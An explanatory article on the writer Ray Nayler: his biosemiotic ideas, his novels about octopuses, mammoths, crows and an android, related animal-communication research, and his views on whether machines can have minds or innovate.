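# Ray Nayler's fiction and essays on nonhuman minds and artificial intelligence

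## Who is Ray Nayler, and what ideas does his work start from?

Ray Nayler (born 1976) is a science fiction writer and former US diplomat, born in Quebec and raised in California. His books are about minds unlike ordinary human ones: octopuses that may have a language, a mammoth with a dead woman's memories, an android, a flock of crows. He has also published essays and given long interviews on how living things communicate and how companies and governments use artificial intelligence. Much of what he says about AI is based on a theory of signs he first encountered as a literature student in the 1990s.

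### Career and books

Nayler grew up in Silicon Valley in a family of engineers. His father worked on computer hardware, and other relatives worked on satellites or in the defence industry, as he recalls in Sentientism's *"The Mountain In The Sea" author Ray Nayler*, a podcast episode of January 2026. He preferred books, and studied modern literature at the University of California, Santa Cruz, where the teaching drew heavily on semiotics, the study of how signs come to have meaning. In a November 2023 interview with the online magazine Blue Labyrinths, he compares reading Kaja Silverman's *The Subject of Semiotics* to a religious experience.

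In 2003 he joined the Peace Corps and went to Turkmenistan to teach English. He learned Turkmen, and then Russian, because his university colleagues, who came from all over the former Soviet Union, spoke it with each other. He then worked in educational exchange and development in Russia, Central Asia and Afghanistan. He joined the US Foreign Service in 2010, according to *Ray Nayler*, an April 2023 profile in the science fiction trade magazine Locus. In *Q&A with Ray Nayler* (Asimov's, 2018), he estimated that he had lived in the United States for only about two and a half years since September 2003.

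This gave Nayler, who writes first contact stories (about humans meeting another intelligent species for the first time), long practice in being misunderstood. He gave Liptak a favourite example in *Learning the language*, an interview held in 2024 and published in 2026. When an American says he doesn't get along with his mother, other Americans find him open and perhaps a little vulnerable. If the remark is translated accurately into Turkmen, the listener hears that the speaker is a bad person whom nobody should trust. The listeners understand the same words differently because they have different backgrounds.

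His first diplomatic posting was to Ho Chi Minh City, as the consulate's officer for environment, science, technology and health. That job gave him the setting of his first novel, the Con Dao islands off southern Vietnam, where he worked with young islanders and the national park and dived at night. It also taught him to use an animal to interest people in a subject. To get people in Vietnam to care about the sea, he started a campaign to save the dugong, a slow and appealing relative of the manatee, modeled on the American "Save the Whales". He later chose the octopus for the novel partly because it, too, would draw people in.

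He returned to the United States in 2022 and advised the marine protected areas staff of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), then moved to a fellowship in science and technology policy at George Washington University. At the time of the Sentientism episode, he was still a diplomat, working at the National Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which keeps a 24-hour line open between Washington and Moscow so that a misunderstanding doesn't turn into a nuclear war.

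Nayler published crime stories, horror and other fiction for years before his first science fiction story, "Mutability", came out in *Asimov's* in 2015. He has since published four books of speculative fiction. SF Encyclopedia's *Nayler, Ray* (2025) records the awards listed below.

- *The Mountain in the Sea* (2022): a marine biologist tries to communicate with a species of octopus that may have begun to use symbols. It won the Locus Award for best first novel.
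- *The Tusks of Extinction* (2024), a novella: Russia has brought back the mammoth, and a murdered elephant expert, her recorded mind now in a mammoth's body, has to teach the herd how to live. It won the Hugo Award for best novella.
- *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025): people in a near future of authoritarian states and AI-run governments try to change the system they live under. Sentientism's list of his prizes in January 2026 had none for it.
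- *Palaces of the Crow* (2026): four young people survive the Second World War in a Lithuanian forest, with the help of very intelligent crows. Nayler told Bernardo (2026) that it came directly out of *Mutual Aid*, Peter Kropotkin's book on cooperation in evolution. It appeared only in May 2026, and no major award for it is on record.

Nayler's story collection *Mender of Sparrows* is reportedly due in early 2027. His *bio and bibliography* lists a novelette of the same title, which *Asimov's* published in 2022.

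### Life as the reading of signs

When asked about his influences, Nayler names Charles Sanders Peirce first. Peirce (1839–1914) was an American logician and philosopher who developed a general theory of signs. In this theory, a sign involves the sign itself, what it stands for, and an interpretation that connects the two. Smoke, for example, becomes a sign of fire only when some creature takes it to mean fire. Peirce also sorted signs by how they connect to their objects. A portrait works by likeness, and smoke works by physical connection. Symbols, which include most words, work by shared convention. The word "dog" is a symbol because speakers agree on its meaning, even though it doesn't look like a dog and wasn't produced by one.

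Nayler takes a few working rules from Peirce as well. He treats the maxim "Do not block the way of inquiry" as a moral command, and he likes Peirce's test of belief, by which people believe whatever they are prepared to act on. He puts Peirce's neglect down to scattered writings and the lack of any academic post. (That is slightly off. Peirce lectured in logic at Johns Hopkins for five years, but never got a permanent chair.)

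The second name is Jesper Hoffmeyer, a biochemist at the University of Copenhagen, whom Nayler calls more or less the father of biosemiotics. Biosemiotics studies life as the exchange and interpretation of signs, from bacteria to human language. Its central proposal, according to the series editors of Brentari's *Jakob von Uexküll*, is that animals, plants and single cells all turn physical signals into signs. Nayler accepts the ordinary physical account of life and adds this one to it, building up from the smallest case.

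When a bacterium detects sugar in the water, it swims towards it, and when it detects a dangerous chemical, it swims away. In chemical terms, a molecule has attached itself to a protein. Nayler argues that the sugar molecule also means something to the bacterium, namely that there is food in that direction, and he sees in this the first hint of what later becomes consciousness. Consciousness here means having experiences, which is separate from intelligence, the ability to solve problems. Nayler suspects that there is something it is like to be a bacterium, but doubts that it can suffer in a way that counts.

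To place its feet well, a fox crossing rough ground has to register where it has just been, where its weight is now and where the next foot should land. It directs the movement towards a state of affairs that doesn't exist yet. Nayler thinks the human self grew out of this. He describes the self as a three-way conversation between past, present and future, laid over the movements of a body, and he warns that this model simplifies a great deal.

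Symbols come at the human end. They let people talk about things that aren't there, including futures that will never happen and pasts that never did, which makes science fiction a distant descendant of the fox's footwork. Nayler refuses to call *The Mountain in the Sea* a book about a sentient octopus because, as he told Locus, every octopus is sentient. The octopuses in the novel differ in that they may have achieved symbolic communication, which gives a species abilities that others lack.

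A sceptic would question the example of the bacterium. Microbiologists can explain how it finds sugar without mentioning meaning. The cell compares the current concentration with the concentration a few seconds ago, and changes direction less often while the concentration is rising. Calling this "interpretation" doesn't predict anything that the chemistry leaves out. The word lets Nayler describe a single continuous process running from the first cells to the reader of a novel. But continuity doesn't show that the first cells had a trace of consciousness, since wings also developed by small steps, in animals whose ancestors couldn't fly at all.

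Nayler told Liptak that a rock doesn't roll downhill because it wants to be at the bottom. Living things, he says, always act for the sake of a future state, if only the state of still being alive, and he calls this a reversal of causality that occurs only with life. Taken literally, that is too strong, because a future meal doesn't cause a bacterium to move toward it. The bacterium moves because of machinery it has now, which it inherited from ancestors that the same machinery kept fed. A weaker version of the claim holds up, since slope and gravity are enough to explain the rock's movement, but nobody can fully explain why a bacterium has sugar sensors without mentioning what they are for.

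Nayler extends the idea to groups. He quotes Hoffmeyer's description of people as "swarms of swarming swarms", and thinks of states, forests and corporations as larger systems with smaller ones nested inside them. In his view, corporations fight for their own survival, even at the expense of the people in them, because they mirror the living beings that made them. He means that corporations behave enough like living things to affect those that are alive, not that they are alive themselves.

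The biologist Jakob von Uexküll, whom biosemioticians count with Peirce among their founders, used *Umwelt* to mean the world as an animal experiences it through its own senses and needs. His best-known example is the tick, whose world contains little more than the smell of a mammal, its warmth and the feel of its skin. Nayler makes a similar point about crows in the Sentientism episode. He says that a crow lives in a flock, that the flock lives in the forest, and that most of what a crow has to navigate is other crows.

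Embodied meaning is the idea that what a creature can mean and understand depends on its body and how it moves. *Wonder and Embodiment*, an essay on Hoffmeyer's aesthetics, applies this idea to humans by tracing the sense of wonder in four literary passages to the movement patterns of an animal that stands upright. Nayler says that his novella *The Tusks of Extinction* is all about the embodiment of meaning. It relies on mind transfer, a fictional technique for recording a person's mind and running it in another body, and Nayler holds that a change of body must also change the thinking.

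### Predicting and predicating

Nayler dislikes the popular idea that science fiction writers try to foresee the future. He says they predicate rather than predict, meaning that they base a story on some change to the world and work out what follows. In *On Writing*, a page of collected statements on his website, he gives the example of Philip K. Dick's story "Roog". Its premise is that garbage collectors are aliens and only dogs know it, which is why dogs bark at them. He also cites the preface to *Frankenstein*, which defends the story's central event as a useful vantage point on human passions even if it is physically impossible. The change need not involve science, so he thinks of the genre as "difference fiction".

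Nayler also avoids forecasts because he thinks long-range ones can't be made. He argued this in an interview with the novelist Eliot Peper, which sippey (2023) quoted in a February blog post. The French theorist Paul Virilio said that whoever invents the ship also invents the shipwreck. Nayler adds that the ship led to the settlement of the Pacific, the *Odyssey*, the slave trade, and the near-extinction of whales. An inventor might foresee the wrecks, but hardly the rest. Nayler thinks expecting anyone to describe the world that AI will eventually produce is like expecting a mastodon hunter of 30,000 years ago to describe the politics of Caribbean pirate crews. He does think people can see some way ahead in the short and medium term, and he wants them to use that foresight to limit the damage.

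If he is right about the genre, the fact that real octopuses don't write is no objection to *The Mountain in the Sea*, and he earns no credit for prediction when a detail of a novel comes true. But Nayler told Locus that hard science fiction, which he sometimes writes, applies current science rigorously and extrapolates from it, and he wants invented worlds to show where the real one might be heading. Such fiction makes conditional claims about how people and institutions would probably act if something changed. A reader has to grant the premise but can still ask whether the consequences follow and whether the biology is correct. Nayler's view of the genre also doesn't shield his essays and interviews from criticism, because there he makes assertions about existing technology in his own voice.

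### An octopus book, then an AI book

Nayler finished *The Mountain in the Sea* around late 2020, and it came out on October 4, 2022. He told Blue Labyrinths that people first saw it as entirely a book about octopuses, and disappointed readers wanted more about octopuses, but by January people saw it as a book about artificial intelligence. He remembers a long and very favourable review in *New Scientist* that didn't mention the octopus once.

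OpenAI had released ChatGPT in between, in November 2022, and it had over 100 million users by the following February, according to *AI Chatbots* (Bryant, 2023). The chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually trained further to be useful. Nayler doesn't mention ChatGPT when he tells this story. The novel's text hadn't changed since October, so the best explanation seems to be the one his interviewer gave, that readers saw the AI in it because everybody had begun talking about AI.

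Other reviews suggest that "entirely" is too strong. The summary in Kirkus Reviews' *The Mountain in the Sea* leads with the octopuses and the corporation that hopes to profit from them. But Wolfe (2022), in *Gary K. Wolfe Reviews The Mountain in the Sea by Ray Nayler*, published in November 2022, already included artificial intelligence in a long list of the characters' preoccupations, which ends "and most of all, octopuses". The focus on octopuses also continued after ChatGPT's release. Boothby (2025), in the scholarly review *The Mountain in the Sea*, closes on the hope the novel offers of communication between species.

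## How hard does he think it is to understand another kind of mind?

Nayler sounds less hopeful than Boothby. He told Liptak that differences in body, culture, environment and perception would make it "nearly impossible to get anywhere" with another intelligent species, even one from Earth. He has since expressed this view more mildly, and his later books describe kinds of understanding that hardly depend on translation.

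### Why a translator isn't enough

Nayler begins his argument with translation between people. He thinks most people assume that replacing each word with its match in another language conveys the speaker's meaning. His Turkmen example shows that the listener also needs cultural background. An American who mentions trouble with his mother expects the listener to know that Americans talk to therapists about their childhoods and complain about family Thanksgivings. The translator passes on the sentence without that background, so the Turkmen listener judges it by the loyalty a son owes his mother, and neither of them has any reason to suspect a mistake.

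Nayler gives Liptak another example from his working life. An American official thanks his host for the meeting and states his business. The host offers tea and asks whether he is married and how many children he has. Nayler thinks this is something like an investigation. The host wants to see how the visitor talks about other people, and how quickly he loses his temper, before deciding how to deal with him. Americans tend to take the questions for ceremony and get through them as fast as politeness allows. Nayler has adopted the host's approach, and asks people who want to get down to business to say a little more about themselves first.

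He reasons that if people with the same kind of body and the same basic needs misread each other like this, a creature with different senses will be far harder to read. That is plausible, but his examples don't fully support it. They concern trust, family and manners, where human societies differ a lot. People almost anywhere understand a scream or a hand held out for food. Nayler can also explain the Turkmen case in a few sentences to readers who have never been to Turkmenistan, and people can clear up such misunderstandings by living somewhere for a couple of years, as Peace Corps volunteers do. The better reason for pessimism about other species is that humans can't live among animals such as octopuses in this way, so they have little chance to learn the context.

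This is also roughly his complaint about *Arrival* (2016), the film of Ted Chiang's "Story of Your Life", in which a linguist learns to read the circular writing of visiting aliens. Nayler admired the film and agrees that it shows the difficulty, but he thinks the real thing would be much harder. In *Almost a Mind Floating in the Ocean*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, he places *Arrival* near *E.T.*, among stories in which meeting another kind of being teaches humans about themselves. He puts *Alien* at the opposite end, and he wanted *The Mountain in the Sea* to fall between them. The linguist in *Arrival* has a great advantage because the aliens come to her lessons. Nayler asks in the essay whether another species would want to deal with humans at all.

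### The octopuses of Con Dao

The novel is a thought experiment on that question. Ha Nguyen, a marine biologist who has spent her career studying octopus intelligence, comes to the Con Dao islands because of local stories about a murderous creature, as tall as a man, that walks upright out of the sea. A technology company has bought the islands and expelled the residents. Ha works with an android, Evrim, and a security officer, Altantsetseg, who speaks through a faulty translating device, so even at the research station nobody can assume they will be understood. Several generations of octopuses live together in a shipwreck offshore. Ania Szremski (2022), in the 4Columns review *The Mountain in the Sea*, describes their nursery, where the young play games, and their altar for the bones of humans they have killed.

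Ha has to work out which changes on an octopus's skin are signals, since octopuses also change colour to hide. Nayler's answer relies on exaptation, the use of a trait for something other than what it evolved to do. Real cephalopods, the group that includes octopuses and cuttlefish, have a display called the "passing cloud", in which dark patches drift across the skin. The octopuses in the novel have come to use this display to communicate, and Nayler drew a set of symbols for them, some of which are on the cover.

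Seeing a symbol is much easier than understanding it. Nayler told GeekWire that the researcher also has to ask how these animals think about the world and what they would base their symbols on. English speakers describe the future as in front of them and a good mood as "up", as one might expect of animals that stand upright and walk forwards. An octopus has no skeleton and can move in any direction, so if meaning comes from the body, Ha can't assume that any human metaphor will carry over.

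Ha makes some progress in understanding the octopuses. Eurozine's *Intelligence is everywhere* describes one octopus that presents itself to her and lets her watch the pictograms running across its skin. The reviewer takes its message to be that both of them are conscious. Later the octopuses make physical signs, something like writing, to tell the humans very rudely to go away. This is the clearest message in the book, but a growling dog can convey the same thing without symbols, so Ha's understanding of it is little evidence of whether she could follow an octopus's story or joke.

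In *A Discussion on the New Novel 'Palaces of the Crow'*, Nayler told Hedges about a reader who had hoped for a moment when the humans suddenly understood everything. Nayler had answered that people can't understand their own mothers half the time. His character Ha is more pessimistic. In a passage that Wolfe quotes, she rejects the kind of first contact story that ends with everyone singing around a campfire, because humans as a species aren't capable of it. Nayler himself told Hedges that he thinks care and mutual aid outweigh destruction in the long run.

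### What real octopuses lack

The review *"The Mountain in the Sea" – Aliens Among Us* (2022), on the blog Babel Niche, says the main thing Nayler had to add to the octopus was a way to pass on its inventions. An octopus can invent hunting techniques and disguises, but a culture also needs to transmit them. According to the Hakai Magazine article *Can We Really Be Friends with an Octopus?*, octopuses of most species fend for themselves, live less than two years, and don't look after their young once the eggs have hatched. Each one therefore starts without anything earlier generations learned. Nayler's shipwreck colony removes these obstacles by having a nursery and overlapping generations.

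Real octopuses sometimes live near one another, but this is closer to company than to teaching. The podcast Many Minds (2023) introduced its interview with Nayler by discussing Octopolis, a site in Jervis Bay, Australia, where octopuses gather. Divers there have counted more than a dozen gloomy octopuses (the name of the species) at once. The animals eat scallops and drop the shells, which give later arrivals firm material for dens. A new octopus therefore gets a better site without learning anything from the earlier ones.

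The octopuses at Octopolis also signal to one another. David Scheel, Peter Godfrey-Smith and Matthew Lawrence reported in 2016 that an octopus that darkens and stands tall is likely to press a fight, while a paler one tends to back off. In Peirce's terms this is closer to smoke than to a word, because the dark skin goes with the aggression and nobody had to agree on what it means. This species' hatchlings drift away in the plankton, so the adults at the site have little chance to meet their offspring, let alone train them.

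In the 1980s the marine biologist Arcadio Rodaniche described the larger Pacific striped octopus living in groups of 30 to 40 on the seafloor off Panama, with mated pairs sharing dens and food. Females of most octopus species lay one batch of eggs and die soon afterwards, but pairs of this species mated repeatedly. Given these observations, Nayler's sociable octopuses are a moderate departure from known octopus behavior, while parents who survive to teach their young a body of knowledge are a much larger one.

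Dominic Sivitilli, a University of Washington neuroscientist who took part in the GeekWire conversation, began studying octopuses as a model of intelligence that evolved separately from ours. Much of an octopus's nervous system is in its arms. Sivitilli compares the arms to smart devices that carry out tasks without their owner knowing how, and he thinks the animal's central consciousness may be only loosely connected to the processing in its arms. If so, a human who asks what "the octopus" means is assuming a unity that an octopus may not have.

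Nayler goes further in his Barnes & Noble essay, where he calls each limb an independent, thinking part of the whole. Some evidence counts against taking that literally. In 2011, Tamar Gutnick and colleagues showed that an octopus can use its eyes to guide a single arm through a maze to food, so the brain can direct an individual arm.

### What the critics object to

Szremski finds the octopus a little too convenient. By 2022 octopuses had already featured in viral videos, bestselling books and an Oscar-winning documentary, and Nayler's publisher was promoting "The Great Octopus Novel". She likes the extracts from the scientific books Nayler invented for his characters, and says she would read those books in full. But she thinks he has mostly remixed recent popular nonfiction, and that the novel gives no sense of what it is like to be the octopus or Ha.

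Nayler wouldn't dispute that the octopus is a hook, since he says he chose it partly to draw people in. He also has a reason to avoid narrating a chapter as an octopus, which would give readers access to a mind that the story treats as out of reach. But Szremski compares the story with China Miéville's *Embassytown* (2011), in which a human narrator conveys how terribly the aliens suffer as they learn to use metaphor. So Nayler could have shown more of how symbols harm the octopuses without entering their minds. He could also have given Ha a fuller inner life without contradicting his theory.

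Boothby, writing in the academic journal *SFRA Review*, loves the book but thinks it fair for some readers to feel "preached to", especially if they already know about octopuses and the Umwelt. The novel's four parts are titled Qualia, Umwelt, Semiosphere and Autopoiesis, and Ha's invented book, *How Oceans Think*, borrows openly from the anthropologist Eduardo Kohn's *How Forests Think*. Wolfe, by contrast, found the characters' speculations more compelling than the adventure around them.

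This is partly a matter of taste, but the teaching does affect how much the novel can prove. Nayler wrote both the octopuses and the scientist who interprets them, so the plot was never going to refute her theory. Readers can learn from the book where the difficulties would lie if he is right about meaning, but not whether he is right.

### Dogs, bats and honeyguides

By 2026 Nayler was stressing how often species understand each other. He told Hedges that people who live with a dog know when it is happy, hungry or in need of affection, and that people who work with horses know their moods. He granted that nobody knows what it is like to be a dog, but argued that people also manage to talk to each other without fully knowing what the other person is thinking.

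He supports this with the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), which also comes up in the novel. Nayler says that everybody quotes the essay and nobody reads it. According to him, people think Nagel showed that a bat's experience is inaccessible to humans, but Nagel mentions that blind people find objects by sound, which gives humans some idea of a bat's sonar. That passage exists, but it is a footnote. In the main text, Nagel argues that imagination tells a person only what it would be like for a human to behave as a bat does, not what it is like for the bat. Boothby finds this stricter view in the novel, reading it as holding that humans can never truly know what it is like to be an octopus.

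Dogs are also the easiest case. They are mammals, they have lived with people for well over ten thousand years, and people have bred them to be good companions. An owner mostly reads a dog's needs and moods, through signs such as the whine that naturally accompanies hunger. A symbol works by convention, which an outsider has to learn from somebody. This distinction between natural signs and symbols resolves most of the conflict between what Nayler told Liptak and what he told Hedges, although he doesn't draw it in either interview.

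Cooperation between people and wild birds in Mozambique is a harder case for the pessimist. Eurozine describes how Yao honey hunters call birds known as honeyguides with a rolled "brrrrr-hm". The birds lead them to bees' nests, tripling the hunters' chances of finding one, and eat the wax once the hunters have cut the nest open. In 2023, Claire Spottiswoode and Brian Wood found that honeyguides in Mozambique respond more readily to the Yao call than to the whistle Hadza hunters use in Tanzania, while Tanzanian honeyguides respond more readily to the whistle. The birds have apparently learned a local human convention. So very different minds can share a conventional signal, at least when both sides want the same thing and the message is as simple as "come and find honey".

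### A mammoth's body and a crow's warning

In *The Tusks of Extinction*, Nayler avoids the problem of translation by putting the mind of Damira, a murdered elephant expert, into a mammoth. The revived mammoths have the bodies of their ancestors but no elders who ever lived in the wild, so Damira has to fill that role. Such elders matter a great deal to real elephants. A 2001 study in Kenya by Karen McComb and colleagues found that elephant families with older matriarchs were better at telling the calls of strangers from those of familiar elephants.

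The mammoths have lost the means of passing knowledge from one generation to the next, which the octopuses had to acquire. The premise is also somewhat hard to reconcile with Nayler's ideas about the body, because Damira has to remain human enough to remember what she knew about elephants and become enough of a mammoth for the others to follow her. We can't test whether a mind could do both, because mind transfer doesn't exist.

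Crows were an odd choice for his next animal, given what he had told Blue Labyrinths in 2023. He said he enjoyed watching the birds at his feeder, but that a bird's eye seems "quite dead" when you look into it, which pushes you back from empathy. He said an octopus's gaze has the opposite effect, and linked this to the octopus having evolved a camera eye much like a human's. But birds have camera eyes too, and inherited them from an ancestor they share with humans, so eye design can't explain the difference. The remark is better evidence about people, who feel close to some animals for reasons that have little to do with those animals' minds.

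In *Palaces of the Crow*, empathy comes from shared history. Neriya, a Jewish girl who wants to be a biologist, has spent many summers feeding and watching the crows near her family's village in Lithuania. In 1941 a crow she calls Buster leads her into the forest, so she escapes the massacre of the village. She and three other young fugitives gradually learn what the birds are telling them. Agranoff (2026), in *Book Review*, quotes a passage in which one of the fugitives hears a distant alarm and recognises what Neriya calls "the bad man" call. They learned its meaning by hearing it often and seeing who turned up afterwards, without anyone translating it.

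Reviewers disagree about how much cleverer these crows are than real ones. tarvolon (2026), in *Historical Speculative Novel Review*, thinks they are clearly cleverer and compares a meeting with them late in the book to first contact. Agranoff insists that the science is real and complains about a reader who took off a star because the crows were "supernaturally smart". Nerds of Feather's *Book Review* (2026) finds the strangest scenes ambiguous enough to have an ordinary explanation. The warning call, at least, is close to fact. John Marzluff's team in Seattle trapped crows while wearing a particular mask, and for years afterwards crows, including some the team had never caught, scolded anyone who wore it.

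Nayler stresses how little people understand about crows. He told Hedges that they hold "trials" of other crows and sometimes kill the accused, and that no biologist can say what the offence was. But calling these events "trials" is the sort of mistake he warns against, because the word assumes a rule and a judgment, and people have only seen a group of crows attacking one of its members.

The novel also gives Neriya a reason not to publish what she has learned. She wants to write it up, but she knows what people might do to the crows if they read it. Unlike the octopuses of Con Dao, who could at least tell humans to leave, the crows depend on her silence. tarvolon thinks the heart of the book is what the survivors owe the birds in return.

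### What scientists have managed to decode

Experiments since the octopus novel partly test Nayler's argument. In 2025 Sophie Cohen-Bodénès and Peter Neri described four arm gestures, which they named "up", "side", "roll" and "crown", that cuttlefish, close relatives of octopuses, make around one another. When they showed films of the gestures to other cuttlefish, those cuttlefish often waved back, and did so more when the film was the right way up. The gestures also send vibrations through the water, and cuttlefish also responded to recordings of these.

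That is good evidence that the movements are signals, but it doesn't establish what any of them means. A cuttlefish that waves back might be threatening, courting or just answering, and the names describe only what the arms do. The experiment got about as far as Ha does when she can see the symbols but has no idea how to read them.

Mélissa Berthet and colleagues got further with wild bonobos in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, also in 2025. They made 700 recordings of calls and noted more than 300 features of the situation around each, such as what the caller was doing and what happened next. From these they worked out roughly what each call was for, and found that bonobos combine calls into pairs whose meaning depends on the meanings of the parts. At tense social moments, for example, bonobos use a call the team glosses as "I would like to" followed by one it glosses as "let's stay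 together".

The glosses are human approximations, but the team did establish something about meaning by recording context on a large scale. This supports Nayler's view of where meaning comes from and counts against his stronger remarks about getting nowhere. But the team was studying one of the species closest to humans, whose faces, hands and quarrels an observer can already partly read. Cohen-Bodénès and Neri had no such advantage with the cuttlefish, and no comparable record of the situations in which the four gestures occurred.

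## Does he think a machine can have a mind or make something new?

In his fiction, Nayler imagines a conscious machine, Evrim, the android who works beside Ha on Con Dao. But he is dismissive of real machines. In *AI and the Rise of Mediocrity* (2023), an essay for *TIME*, he wrote that there is no such thing as artificial intelligence and that programs like ChatGPT will never write a great novel.

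### An android who can't forget

Nayler described Evrim to Locus as the world's "first and maybe last android". Evrim has no sex or gender, and the name is Turkish for "evolution". They live in exile on the islands because they became too humanlike for the outside world to accept. Nayler hadn't planned the character. He told Liptak he was writing a beach scene, without knowing who the third member of the research team would be, when Evrim rose up in front of Ha. He knew then that he had a book, because he could write about several ways of being intelligent.

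Evrim remembers everything exactly. When Blue Labyrinths asked about this, Nayler returned to his model of the self as a three-way conversation between past, present and future, which he traces to the way an animal places its feet. In this model, people revise their picture of who they were and who they might become as their present situation changes, which would explain why memories are so malleable. He told Sentientism that a memory is a story the mind tells itself about where it is, why it is there and where it could go next, rather than a record of events.

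Evrim can't adjust memories of the past to suit a new present or plan. Nayler thinks this would be horrifying for a person and might eventually have very bad results. He asks how an addict could picture a different future while constantly recalling, in detail, everything they once did to get the drug.

The interviewer compared Evrim to the title character of Jorge Luis Borges's "Funes the Memorious" (1942), and Nayler accepted the comparison. Funes, a young man in Uruguay, falls from a horse and afterwards can't forget anything. He needs a whole day to recall a day, and it bothers him that a dog seen from the side has the same name as that dog seen from the front a minute later. Borges's narrator suspects that Funes can't really think, since thinking means leaving out differences. Evrim, however, can generalise well enough to do research but, if Nayler is right, can't revise.

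By Nayler's own theory of signs, this argument has a gap, because a memory can stay the same while its meaning changes. Someone might remember a parent's angry words exactly but understand them quite differently after having children. In Peirce's terms, the person interprets the same sign in a new way. Recovering addicts don't have to forget either; Alcoholics Anonymous asks its members to list the people they have harmed.

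Real cases don't settle the matter. Jill Price, whom memory researchers in California described in 2006, could recall nearly every day of her life since her early teens and found it exhausting. Others with the same ability say they enjoy it. But none of them has a memory like Evrim's. Lawrence Patihis and colleagues tested 20 people with the ability in 2013 and found them as prone to false memories as anyone else.

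Nayler wanted readers to feel uneasy about who Evrim might become. He told Blue Labyrinths that he wanted to show how a created mind differs from a human one, and the mistakes people might make trying to create "a truly artificial intelligence". An engineer would probably consider perfect recall an improvement on human memory. The worry is that builders could copy a mind's abilities but remove a weakness that the mind depended on.

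### A robot teacher's answer

The machine in "Muallim" (2021), a short story that won the *Asimov's* readers' poll, is much humbler. The title is Azerbaijani for "teacher". According to Tangent Online's review of the November/December 2021 issue, the government sends a robot to improve education in a mountain village in Azerbaijan. The school has very few pupils, the robot lacks technical support, and some villagers attack it, but it finds other ways to be useful.

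In Cosmic Log's *Dictators weaponize new technologies in fact and fiction*, a 2025 article based on a podcast interview, Nayler recommended the story to people thinking about the future of AI. In his retelling, someone asks the robot whether it is conscious, and it answers that they should instead be asking whether it is useful to them as a society. Nayler holds himself to much the same standard. He told Peper that when pressed on what he wants to do in the world, he usually says he wants to be of use.

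The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019), in *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?*, also called it the wrong question, for a different reason. He thought people should not create conscious humanoid agents and should instead create something more like oracles, with no fear of death and no loves or hates to distract them. Dennett was advising people on what to build, whereas Nayler's villagers already have the robot and must decide what to do with it.

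The robot's answer is sensible advice for a village deciding whether to keep its teacher, but it doesn't settle whether the people who attacked the robot wronged anybody. That depends on whether the robot can suffer. Nayler seems to agree, since he told Sentientism that he thinks sentience is what makes a being matter morally. A society can also find a suffering creature extremely useful, as the history of slavery shows. So it is safer to take the answer as the robot's opinion than as Nayler's ethics.

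### The argument of the *TIME* essay

In the essay, Nayler writes about real machines in his own voice. He begins by describing a parking lot where he found five cars identical to his own, and a checkout line where half the people were wearing the same brand of shoes as he was. He says the new tools work because people are predictable. In his view, ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney aren't conscious, intelligent minds. They analyse what people wrote and drew before to calculate the most likely next word or the colour of the next pixel. He considers this good enough for lists, notes, website filler and bland essays.

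Nayler argues that creative work relies on leaps of logic, odd juxtapositions and one particular person's experience, so it is about the *least* predictable next word. A program that looks for the most likely next word can only remix what already exists. He concludes that AI will never replace human inventiveness. He also denies that using it makes people artists, any more than assembling an IKEA bookshelf makes him a carpenter.

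Nayler worries that AI won't *need* to produce anything great. He compares it to Henry Ford's factories, where unskilled workers repeating a single task replaced craftsmen. Mass production needed replaceable workers, and Nayler thinks it also needed replaceable buyers who had learned to accept "good enough". His example is the supermarket tomato. It travels a long way by truck and often tastes of nothing, but shoppers don't know how bad it is until they bite into an heirloom tomato. He expects the same to happen with stories and pictures, until people can no longer judge quality or originality.

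### Present products and possible minds

Nayler's claim that AI doesn't exist is mostly consistent with his inventing a conscious android in his fiction. He was denying that programs already in use in 2023 were AI, while the "truly artificial intelligence" he mentioned to Blue Labyrinths is something people might one day try to create. He also often points out that a novel's premise isn't a forecast.

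But the denial treats consciousness and intelligence as the same thing. A program could solve problems without experiencing anything, so even proof that ChatGPT isn't conscious wouldn't show that it isn't intelligent. Nayler is more careful with animals, insisting that every octopus is sentient whether or not it uses symbols. A language model may be the reverse, very good with symbols but experiencing nothing. He was also more careful in 2022, when he told GeekWire that humans don't understand their own intelligence very well. People call an AI intelligent when it decides as a human would, he said, so they are only measuring how much it resembles them. If so, denying that an AI is intelligent is about as hard to justify as claiming that it is.

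Nayler doesn't say in these conversations what a machine would need to have a mind, but his account of animals suggests an answer. He told Sentientism that consciousness arose because living things had to find their way through real space. He treats every sense as a form of proprioception, the sense of where one's own body is. As an animal's surroundings become more complex, it has to take more account of itself, and in a flock or a society it has to navigate the others as well. He thinks any system that can make choices probably has some degree of self-awareness. Evrim, who has a body and lives among others, meets most of these conditions. The ChatGPT of November 2023 had no body and kept nothing from one conversation to the next.

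On their own, those conditions are too easy to meet. A robot vacuum cleaner maps the room, tracks its own position and plans a route back to its charger, but hardly anyone thinks it is self-aware. Nayler could answer that the vacuum cleaner isn't alive, and so has nothing at stake.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth makes a similar case in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*. He argues that a brain's main function is to keep its body alive, which it does by predicting and regulating the body's condition, and he thinks moods and the basic feeling of being alive come from this regulation. The process depends on cells that constantly rebuild themselves, so it probably can't be separated from living matter and run as a program, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. Seth admits that this is a minority view and that he has no conclusive argument for it. In *AI and Consciousness*, the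 philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) objects that nobody has properly explained why something that doesn't rebuild itself couldn't be conscious. He adds that a robot could find its own energy, replace its own parts and repair its own shell. He concludes only that people will have built thousands or millions of machines whose consciousness is disputed before anyone knows whether they are conscious. Seth's argument supports Nayler's view of ChatGPT, but Seth is less certain than Nayler is in the *TIME* essay. Schwitzgebel's position is closer to what Nayler told Peper, that people can't even agree on what "think" and "feel" mean.

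### What a predictor can do

The claim that AI can't truly innovate has held up less well. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives somewhat more than *n* pairs. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any positive ε, the number of pairs stays below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved this, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. By July a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem about when polynomial formulas can be reversed, had also been found with the AI model Fable. Terence Tao wrote that month, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, that the counterexample is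 extremely quick to check but very unlikely to be found by brute force.

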